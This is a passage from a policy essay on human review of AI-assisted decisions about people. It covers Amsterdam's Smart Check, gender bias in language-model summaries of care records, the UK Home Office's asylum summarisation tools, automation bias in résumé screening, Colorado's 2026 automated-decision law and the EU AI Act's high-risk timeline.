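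The city abolished the Participation Council soon afterwards, in January 2024. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024), it did so because an evaluation had found that the council was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check. A year later, the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor. The city executive must expressly consider any advice that the new body submits on time, but may reject it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join because the rules limit how long anyone can serve.

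Research suggests that this limited influence is typical. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten interviews. The guidance recommends involving affected people partly to give them more power over decisions, but companies mostly involve people to serve customers or comply with rules. The paper also cites a review of 80 academic projects, most of which gave participants no influence over the core objectives. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes the same problem in public bodies, where experts define the task and control later changes while the public gives feedback.

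Participation can do more when it starts early. *The Right to AI* (2025) compares nine projects. In one of them, WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for distributing donations. On historical data, the algorithm distributed donations more fairly than people had. But everyone involved in WeBuildAI wanted the donations to reach people, whereas welfare recipients in Amsterdam disputed whether the city should build its system at all.

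There is little evidence on how often participation changes a system, partly because few projects record what happened to people's advice. Two papers address this problem. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps only participatory projects that document a way for people to influence decisions. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links each contribution to the change it caused. In Amsterdam, such a ledger would have recorded the removal of age as a change and the advice to stop as a request the city did not follow.

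Other safeguards may not make up for the lack of a right to refuse. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition to it.

A full veto for recipients would have drawbacks. Fifteen people cannot easily speak for the roughly 35,000 Amsterdammers on welfare, and taxpayers and future applicants also have a stake in the system. A veto could also block a model that reduced wrongful investigations. But the officials who wanted to build Smart Check should not have been the ones to decide whether the recipients' objection was good enough. The city could instead have required the elected council to consider the recipients' advice and a written reply, then vote on the project before any real applicant received a score. De Zwart also suggested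 using the technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Mistakes in that system would still matter, but they would be less likely to lead to an investigation.

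## Case summaries and advice reviewed by a human

Organisations that use AI to decide about people often say that the model only assists and a person decides. Workday, for example, says that employers make the hiring decisions, not its software. In Amsterdam, employees investigated each application that Smart Check flagged before anyone decided on it. Human review protects people only if the reviewer can notice when the model's output is wrong and is willing to depart from it.

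### Care records with the gender swapped

A summary can influence a decision without recommending one, because it determines which facts a busy reader sees. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman, of the London School of Economics, used matched pairs to test whether summaries of English care records change with the person's gender.

The records came from a London council and covered 2010 to 2020. Rickman took the passages in which social workers describe an older person's needs and had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, rewrite each one with the gender changed. For example, "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", while her age, reduced mobility and one-bedroom flat stayed the same. Rickman left out records that would make no sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. This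 left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

Four models summarised both versions of each record: Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024. Each model worked at six length limits, producing 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries in total.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in tone, topics or choice of words. BART and T5 showed some differences, and Gemma showed the most. The table shows how many times some words appeared in Gemma's summaries.

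| Word | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

"Text" is common in the first column because Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs"), but began a man's with the care needs themselves. "Despite" often introduced a statement that a woman was coping. In one pair of summaries, an 84-year-old man living alone had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while a woman with the same record was described as independent despite her limitations. In another, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which the woman's summary called "health complications". Overall, Gemma used words about physical health about 5% more often for men than for women, and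 words about mental health about 8% more often for men.

Councils allocate care according to need, so a care manager who reads that a woman is coping may offer her less help, or later help, than a man with the same needs. Rickman did not test this, because no care manager used the summaries. Meeting the person should correct some false impressions, though Rickman thinks expecting it to correct them all is optimistic.

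A reviewer would struggle to notice this bias. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original records and found only 18 invented ones among nearly 1.6 million possibilities, so Gemma's gender gap came mainly from omissions. A care manager may question an invented diagnosis because it doesn't fit the person in front of them, but an omission gives them nothing to question. They also see only one version of the record, and it is true that the woman had health complications. Because the pattern is visible only across hundreds of pairs, the council or the developer has to compare them before anyone relies on the summaries.

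A council choosing between these two newer models could have avoided the measured bias by picking Llama 3. But Llama 3 is not necessarily safe for every task, as Rickman cites another experiment that found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia content. Both models are small and old by current standards, and the records were under 500 words, while a real file can cover decades. The findings support testing each model on the records it will summarise more than they support preferring any particular developer.

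### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses language models in asylum decisions. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises official information about conditions in an applicant's country. The ministry tested both between May and December 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

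Caseworkers who used the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Caseworkers logged their own times, and the comparison group for the summary tool handled only 95 cases.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker received it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Quality assessors later checked a sample of decisions and found that about the same share were sound with and without the tool. The Home Office concluded that the summaries had not affected the quality of decisions. But human review depends on caseworkers noticing faults, and the pilot could not show whether they would, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty.

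Caseworkers had mixed opinions of the summaries. Of the 26 who answered the survey, 77% said the tool helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. Some saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. In 11 interviews, no caseworker thought that a summary had influenced a decision. Opinions of the search tool were similarly mixed. Of 39 respondents, 79% were confident that its answers were accurate and 54% wanted to keep it.

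The pilot only partly tested whether the tools affected nationalities differently. For the summary tool, outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the two groups of caseworkers, and the ministry acknowledged that it had too few cases to test other characteristics fully. Even the nationality comparison could probably detect only a large difference. If a quarter of the cases involved that nationality, it compared about 84 decisions with about 24. If half of those claims succeeded, only a gap of about 23 percentage points or more between the groups' success rates would have been statistically significant. For the search tool, outcomes were similar across nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum.

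The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and monitoring them closely afterwards. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group, says the search tool was rolled out to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. Open Rights Group is a digital rights organisation that campaigns against this use of AI. Its report draws on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information requests, and identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

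Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries, about 0.3% of the estimated total. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed at the first stage. The specialists examined 56 at a second stage and failed 30, or 15% of the whole sample. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but Open Rights Group could not establish what counted as a failure, so the standards may have differed. If the sample was representative, 15% of the estimated 70,000 cases in those months would be roughly 10,000 faulty summaries and, unlike in the pilot, no specialist was removing them first. A minister said in August that testing of the search tool had stopped.

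An applicant might spot a mistake in a summary at once, but the Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses the tools. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that applicants may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary of it. According to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*, lawyers commissioned by the campaigners concluded that not telling applicants is probably unlawful.

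Ministers answer criticism by saying that caseworkers make the decisions. In April 2026 Alex Norris, then a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the summary tool follows the "human in the loop" principle and that decision-makers cannot use it to decide a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). The tool produces no verdict, but *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) notes that both tools write new text instead of only retrieving existing text. If a summary leaves out the date of an arrest and the caseworker later finds the claim vague, the omission has affected the decision even though a person made it. Caseworkers still have the transcript, but the tool saves time by reducing how long they spend on it.

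The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration may soon examine the tools. In October 2026, WIRED reported that the inspector had asked the campaigners for more information while planning the following year's inspections. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) adds that the inspector had found the effectiveness and reliability of one tool "varied" the year before. The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations.

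### How closely people follow biased advice

A reviewer who has all the evidence may still defer to the model. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. It matters a great deal in hiring, where only 21% of companies let software reject applicants without human review, according to a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports a University of Washington experiment that measured how far people follow racially biased advice.

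The researchers recruited 575 people online to screen résumés for 16 jobs, and 528 of them provided usable data. Half of the jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper. In each round, a participant saw five male candidates and had four minutes to choose three for an interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

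Participants completed the first round without advice. In each of the other three, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The recommendations were neutral in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in a third, in random order. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, but they based the moderate bias on the results of running résumés through three real language models. They reversed the direction of the bias for some participants.

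Because participants had to choose three candidates, they always picked more from one group than the other. The table shows how often the advice favoured White candidates and how often the participants did.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
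| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from it. They resisted severely biased advice a little, but still followed it 85% to 91% of the time. Without advice, they had treated the groups about equally, so the bias in their later choices came from the recommendations.

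Participants could pick at most two White candidates out of three, so the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of those chosen were White. If two of the three are White in 90% of rounds and one is White in the rest, each White candidate has a 95% chance of selection and each other candidate has a 55% chance. The impact ratio is then 0.58, far below the four-fifths threshold.

The study's design probably made people more willing to follow the advice than they would be in many real decisions. The four main candidates were equally good and participants had to leave one out, so following a recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie. The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, which suggests that some were reading in a hurry, but the researchers excluded those rounds. Recruiters also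 work quickly, though, when they have many similar applications to read.

Taking an implicit association test before screening the résumés may have reduced the effect. The test measures how quickly someone links a racial group with ideas such as high status, and employers already use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it first chose candidates who defied the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. This is promising but uncertain, because none of the individual comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant.

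Scepticism about the advice helped only sometimes. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severely biased advice matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist familiar biases more easily. Models can also acquire unfamiliar ones, such as the recent tilt towards Black and female applicants. Hiring experience made no detectable difference in an exploratory analysis.

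These results also weaken the Home Office's interview evidence. People can follow advice closely while believing it doesn't matter to them, so a caseworker's sense of independence is a poor measure of a summary's influence.

### Can a duty of human review make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) presents the most developed case against relying on human review. It examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress officials' discretion to disagree with the machine, and 7 call for human involvement that is "meaningful" in some way.

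Green argues first that people usually cannot do what these policies ask of them. Some defer too much to the algorithm, as when police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Others disagree with it in harmful ways. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's output does not reliably help, because explanations can increase trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

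The second part of the argument is that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it leads people to accept a flawed tool. An agency can promote the tool as more accurate than its staff and, when critics object, reply that the staff are in control. If something goes wrong, the person who used the tool is blamed. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, and the police chief blamed the detectives' poor investigation. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detectives had not chosen to buy it.

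Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that never does. This objection applies less to the Home Office's summaries, since a summary could save time without changing any outcome. But the summaries would then have to include everything important, and the ministry's own specialists have found that some do not.

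The best reply to Green is that the evidence is stronger against careless review than against review itself. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors. Green cites this result as an exception, but it shows that reviewers can sometimes correct an algorithm. In the Washington experiment, participants rejected about a tenth of the most biased advice, all of which would have taken effect without a reviewer. Wilson and colleagues would keep people in the process because people are flexible, can weigh moral considerations and can answer for a decision.

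Green does not want to remove reviewers either. Before an agency used an algorithm for important decisions, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee the tool, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. Tests would begin with ordinary people in a laboratory and continue with the officials who would use the tool. For decisions that depend heavily on individual judgement, such as asylum, Green would allow an algorithm to play a part only if rigorous research had shown a benefit.

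The two positions are therefore closer than they look. They differ mainly over tools that Green considers unjust even when accurate, such as police facial recognition, which better review would only make harder to oppose. Few people would consider an accurate summary of a transcript unjust. For summaries, the disagreement is about whether reviewers catch enough mistakes, and the agency should have to show that they do.

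### What effective review requires

Most of the policies Green examined did not mention meaningful review, and none defined it. Colorado's law on automated decisions now defines it and exempts some summarising tools. The EU AI Act imposes its own oversight duties for high-risk uses. Whatever the legal wording, a reviewer needs time, evidence and authority, and the organisation needs to measure the results.

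The tool saved caseworkers 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without it and about 49 with it. If managers fill all of the saved time with extra cases, nobody will have time to check the summary against 50 pages of testimony. An agency should first measure how long a proper check takes and subtract that from the time saved, which may leave no saving for some tools.

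Each statement in a summary should link to the passage it came from, which would have addressed the asylum caseworkers' most practical complaint. Links don't show what the model left out, so the reviewer also needs the original document and a reason to open it. According to Green, people made better decisions in experiments when they recorded a preliminary judgement before seeing the machine's. For example, a recruiter could rate a résumé before seeing its score, and a caseworker could list the main points of a claim soon after the interview, then compare the list with the summary. The agency should also show the summary to the applicant, who knows the facts best.

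Reviewers need the authority to reject the tool's output without being penalized. Some agencies make staff justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless or prejudiced overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the tool easier than rejecting its output, especially for someone with a daily target. It would be fairer to ask for a short reason whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the output. Reviewers also need a way to report a repeated fault to someone who can have the tool changed or withdrawn, because correcting it case by case doesn't help people whose reviewer misses it.

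An override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. A rate near zero is a warning sign, but a higher rate does not prove that review works. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 summaries, of which 150 are faulty, and staff in each office reject 60, an override rate of 6%. In the first office, 54 of the rejected summaries are faulty, so reviewers catch 36% of the faulty summaries. In the second, only 9 are faulty, so reviewers catch 6%, which is what they would catch on average by rejecting 60 at random.

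To tell such offices apart, specialists have to check a random sample of the summaries that staff accepted as well as those they rejected. An agency can also add errors to copies of closed cases and count how many its staff find, which puts no applicant at risk. It should compare the results by applicants' nationality, race, sex and disability, since reviewers may correct mistakes more readily for some groups than others.

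Even excellent reviewers would miss the kind of bias that Rickman found, because no single summary reveals it. Organisations therefore need to test the model with matched pairs, as well as testing the staff, and decide in advance which results would make them stop using the model. The Home Office's specialists failed at least 15% of the summaries they sampled between April and July 2026, and caseworkers were still using the tool in October.

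## Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado has passed two laws on automated decisions in two years. The first, in 2024, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating. The second replaces it on January 1, 2027, and gives each person who gets an unfavourable decision the right to an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and sometimes a human review. It also defines meaningful human review.

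### From a duty of care to individual rights

The 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, applied to "high-risk" AI systems used in important decisions. Besides the duty of care, it required risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which the law firm Davis Polk counts among its most controversial parts. The duty of care concerned everyone a system assessed, so a company that had never compared its refusal rates between groups might have breached it even if no applicant had complained.

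Nobody knows how well this would have worked, because the act never took effect. After critics objected to it, Governor Jared Polis convened a working group, and the replacement includes several of the group's recommendations, according to FPF, a privacy think tank. Legislators introduced the new bill on May 1, 2026 and held the final vote on May 12, with only one senator and six representatives opposed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

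The new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Discrimination remains illegal under other Colorado law. The act requires courts to divide fault for it between developer and deployer according to each one's part in the violation, and a contract generally cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended or agreed to. These provisions would matter in a case like Mobley's, where the vendor says that employers make the decisions.

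### What people can ask for

The act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, including benefits. A deployer must give notice before using a covered system, but a prominent public statement or link near where people apply is enough. As in New York, many applicants may never see the notice.

If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it within 30 days. This applies to refusals, cuts and some cases of materially worse prices or terms. The notice must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

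The statute does not expressly require reasons for the decision, but the attorney general published a first draft of rules in August that would. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a deployer would have to state the main reasons specifically and could not just refer to internal standards, much as in federal rules on credit denials. A deployer that could not accurately explain why the system influenced the decision would break the rule. This standard would be hard to meet with language models, whose stated reasons often do not match their decisions.

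People can also ask for the personal data behind the decision and correct factual mistakes, but the right doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. A software engineer could correct a record that omitted their SQL experience but could not dispute a score of 55 as too low. Under the August draft, the engineer could then ask the employer to repeat the decision with the corrected record.

Developers must describe a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and tell deployers about updates likely to change its output. A deployer should therefore learn when the developer replaces the model, though nobody has to test the new version. In New York, an audit can remain valid after the developer replaces the audited model. Colorado also requires developers and deployers to keep records for three years that demonstrate compliance, such as version numbers and change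 logs.

### A benefits claim, summarised and then judged

Suppose a woman claims a disability benefit and her file is 60 pages long. A benefits officer asks a language model to summarise it, reads the summary, and then asks the same model whether to approve the claim. The model recommends refusing the claim, and the officer refuses it.

The act applies only if a system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The recommendation to refuse fits this definition unless the officer would have refused without it.

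The act excludes any tool that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. It separately excludes using a system to summarise information for a human, as long as the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

| What the officer asks for | What happens | Does the act apply? |
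|---|---|---|
| A summary | The model lists diagnoses, income and dates, and the officer refuses | No |
| A summary | The model writes that she "manages well despite her condition", and the officer refuses | Unclear |
| A recommendation | The model recommends refusal, and the officer refuses | Yes, unless the officer decided independently |
| A recommendation | The model recommends approval, but the officer refuses | Probably not |

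The second row is unclear. The August proposals define an inference as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion", and "manages well" is arguably a characterisation, so this use might not qualify for the exclusion that forbids inferences. The agency would instead rely on the exclusion for summarising tools, which has no such condition. Rickman found that one model used this kind of wording more often about women than about men.

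The first row shows the more serious gap. If the summary leaves out a hospital letter and the officer refuses the claim for lack of evidence, the act doesn't require the agency to tell the claimant that it used a model or to offer her a review. The word "solely" offers some protection, because an officer who also asks the same model for a recommendation is no longer using it only to summarise. An agency could get around this by using separate products for summaries and recommendations.

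It is also uncertain whether the act applies to the agency. The act covers decisions about public benefits, but it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", and a state agency could argue that it doesn't do business. A private contractor that decides claims for the state would have a much weaker argument. The act also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a system like Amsterdam's Smart Check, even though that system's flags led to investigations.

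**Chatbots.** The law also excludes technology that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language, as long as nobody markets, configures or intends it for use in consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids that use.

If the officer pastes the claim into a public chatbot whose terms contain such a ban and asks for a recommendation, the terms alone should not exempt the agency. The officer intends to use the answer in a decision, and an agency could otherwise escape the law by breaking the chatbot's terms. The ban helps the developer, which has no duty to document a use it never offered and is not liable under the act for discrimination that results from that use. The agency would then be responsible for a system that the developer had told it very little about.

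### How much influence is too much

In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two tests of whether an output is too minor to count as a material influence on a decision. Under the strict test, a deployer could disregard an output only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the looser test, it could also disregard an output if other evidence played a significantly larger role. Both tests presume material influence if the decision-maker saw a score, recommendation or similar output about the person before deciding and the decision agreed with it.

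The tests differ in how a deployer can overcome that presumption. Under the strict test, it could show that the officer recorded a judgement before seeing the output. Under the looser test, it would only need to show that the officer had the authority and knowledge to decide, and reviewed substantial other information that supported the decision. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, concluded that the looser test would make it easier for companies to claim that the act doesn't apply to them.

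The department chose the looser test in its revised draft of October 6, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), which presents the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The Chamber welcomed that choice but wants the department to stop treating agreement between the output and the decision as a trigger for the presumption. It argues that the rule confuses correlation with causation, because a skilled officer will often reach the same conclusion as an accurate tool.

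The Chamber is right that agreement proves little. If an officer and a model each judge 90% of claims correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of claims (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if neither influences the other. But the Chamber's alternative would be worse, because it would only ask whether the decision-maker understood the subject, reviewed relevant information independently and could reject the output. People in the University of Washington experiment had all the résumés and could reject the advice, yet they mostly followed it. An employer could describe such a process as independent review.

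Recording an officer's judgement in advance would show whether the officer decides independently or follows the model. It takes little time and would protect honest deployers, so the department should have kept it as the main way to overcome the presumption.

### Human review, if it is commercially reasonable

Someone who gets an adverse outcome can ask for meaningful human review. The act requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence and doesn't default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations, the data it uses and the main factors that produced the result. In the disability claim, the reviewer therefore could not rely on the model's summary.

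However, a deployer must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. Under the August draft, what is reasonable would depend on factors such as the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of a review and the deployer's size. The deployer would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. Review would be presumed reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need.

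The draft gives the example of a tenant who loses a lease because software counted rule violations without recording that an investigation had cleared the tenant. The landlord would have to consider the new evidence unless that was impossible or could not change the result. A shopper who was refused a store credit card would get a much more limited review, which could end if the reviewer found that the software had worked properly and the shopper's credit score was below the cutoff.

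The August draft also addresses known weaknesses of human review. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision and could not use an automated decision system. The reviewer would have to give written reasons whether they upheld or overrode the decision. The deployer would have 45 days to respond. Where possible, it would also have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime, which could matter as much as the review to someone about to lose a benefit.

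SIFMA (2026), a financial-industry group, asked the department to let companies refuse to review high-volume decisions, such as job and credit-card rejections, if review would be commercially unreasonable and the letter stated the criteria. That would weaken the right to review in the cases that software is most likely to decide with little human involvement. The Chamber also objects that the October draft is too prescriptive, arguing that the statute requires only a trained reviewer who can override the decision. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software's output.

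### The rules before they take effect

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and review by January 1, 2027. The act does not make its start conditional on completing these rules, although Davis Polk describes it that way. The department could still change its October draft when it held a public hearing on October 26. Business groups at the hearing complained about the short timetable and conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties under them, or a grace period.

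The Chamber also opposes two disclosures in the October draft. Deployers would have to name every source of an applicant's data, including those used by their vendors and data brokers, and reveal any score or ranking. The Chamber argues that tracing every source may be impossible and that people could use the scores to work out how a fraud or credit model operates. The first argument is stronger than the second when the data passed through several companies before reaching the deployer. A single score reveals little about a model, and without it, applicants can hardly tell whether the software or a recruiter rejected them.

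The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. The looser test supports that concern, because a company can avoid sending explanations or offering review by concluding that its staff gave more weight to other evidence. As in New York, the company makes that judgement first, and a rejected applicant may never learn of it.

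### Enforcement, xAI and the federal government

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to notify, explain, correct and review. A claimant who never receives a letter can complain but cannot sue over the missing letter, though they can still sue for discrimination under existing law. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible, but can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations.

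The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act applies for only half of that year, but the sum still suggests lawmakers expected little active investigation. New York's experience shows what can happen when enforcement depends on complaints. Colorado's letters should make it easier to complain, because they tell people a system played a part in the decision. But a company that wrongly decides it is exempt won't send them.

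In April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to challenge the 2024 act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended as a result. The suspension probably concerns the 2024 act, because the suit challenged that law and the new one does not apply to decisions made before January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives January 1 as the start date and does not mention a suspension. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, which implies that enforcement will go ahead.

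The federal government has opposed state AI laws too. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results. The order cannot repeal a state law, and its argument is much weaker against the new act, which doesn't require anyone to change a model's output. But Colorado has also dropped the part of its law that most directly addressed discrimination.

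### How other states divide the responsibility

California's new rules under its consumer privacy law also apply from January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, while Colorado's act has no minimum size. They also apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them if a recruiter understands the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. California's rules do not cover public benefits.

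Where California's rules do apply, they give people more control than Colorado's new act. Businesses must let people either opt out of the automated process beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards. Some hiring tools that only assess ability are exempt from this requirement, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. Unlike Colorado's act, this exemption gives employers a reason to test for differences between groups.

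Illinois's ban on AI with a discriminatory effect addresses discrimination more directly than Colorado's law does, and New Jersey's civil rights rules also apply disparate-impact liability to automated tools. Connecticut, like Colorado, relies more on disclosure. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. Applicants in Illinois and New Jersey have a stronger claim against an unfair result, while those in Colorado are more likely to learn how a company reached it. An applicant would need both a strong legal claim and that information to challenge a biased system effectively.

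### Can individual rights reveal a pattern?

Suppose an agency uses a model's recommendations to decide claims from 1,000 migrants and 1,000 other people. Everyone whose claim it refuses gets a letter and can ask for review. Migrants ask less often, perhaps because they fear trouble with the authorities, and reviewers correct every mistake they see:

| | Migrants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 300 | 200 |
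| Wrongly refused | 120 | 40 |
| Ask for review | 15 | 40 |
| Get the refusal overturned | 6 | 8 |
| Remain wrongly refused | 114 | 32 |

The agency made three times as many wrong refusals among migrants, but more of the successful reviews came from the other group. An attentive manager might notice that reviewers overturned 40% of the migrants' refusals and 20% of the others', but with so few reviews, chance could easily produce that difference.

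The letters would not reveal the pattern either. Each might correctly state that the claimant had not proved where they lived, but none would show that migrants had to give the model more proof than others did. Even if a legal-aid office collected all 500 letters, it could not calculate an impact ratio, because people whose claims succeed do not get a letter. Only the agency knows how many claims succeeded and how many were refused, and the act does not require it to record claimants' backgrounds or compare results. Under the August draft, deployers could choose to publish how often their system produced each common output, but they would not have to show differences between groups.

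Individual rights can still help people build a group case. If applicants can use letters from several employers to identify the same system and version, they have better evidence of a common cause than Mobley had when he sued. The attorney general could also investigate after a cluster of complaints, but both routes require someone to suspect discrimination first.

Colorado could fix much of this without restoring the whole 2024 act. It could require deployers to compare adverse outcomes between groups each year, including for uses where the AI only summarises information, and to keep the results for three years, like their other records. Deployers should also have to send the results to the attorney general, because employers in New York could commission an audit and then decline to publish it.

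## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, works more like product-safety law than Colorado's law, which mostly gives people rights after a decision. Most of the Act's duties must be met before anyone uses a system. Developers of systems for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, will have to check them for bias, and deployers will have to supervise them. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply.

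The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to start on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on social scoring and several other practices |
| July 27, 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive data to test for bias |
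| August 2, 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, and enforcement of the bans |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for hiring, credit, benefits and other listed uses |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Some private employers' systems may never have to comply. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A vendor that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting those duties. This exemption may not last long for tools built on language models, because developers often retire old models. But the regulation does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, so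 a vendor worried about losing the exemption has a reason to keep an outdated model.

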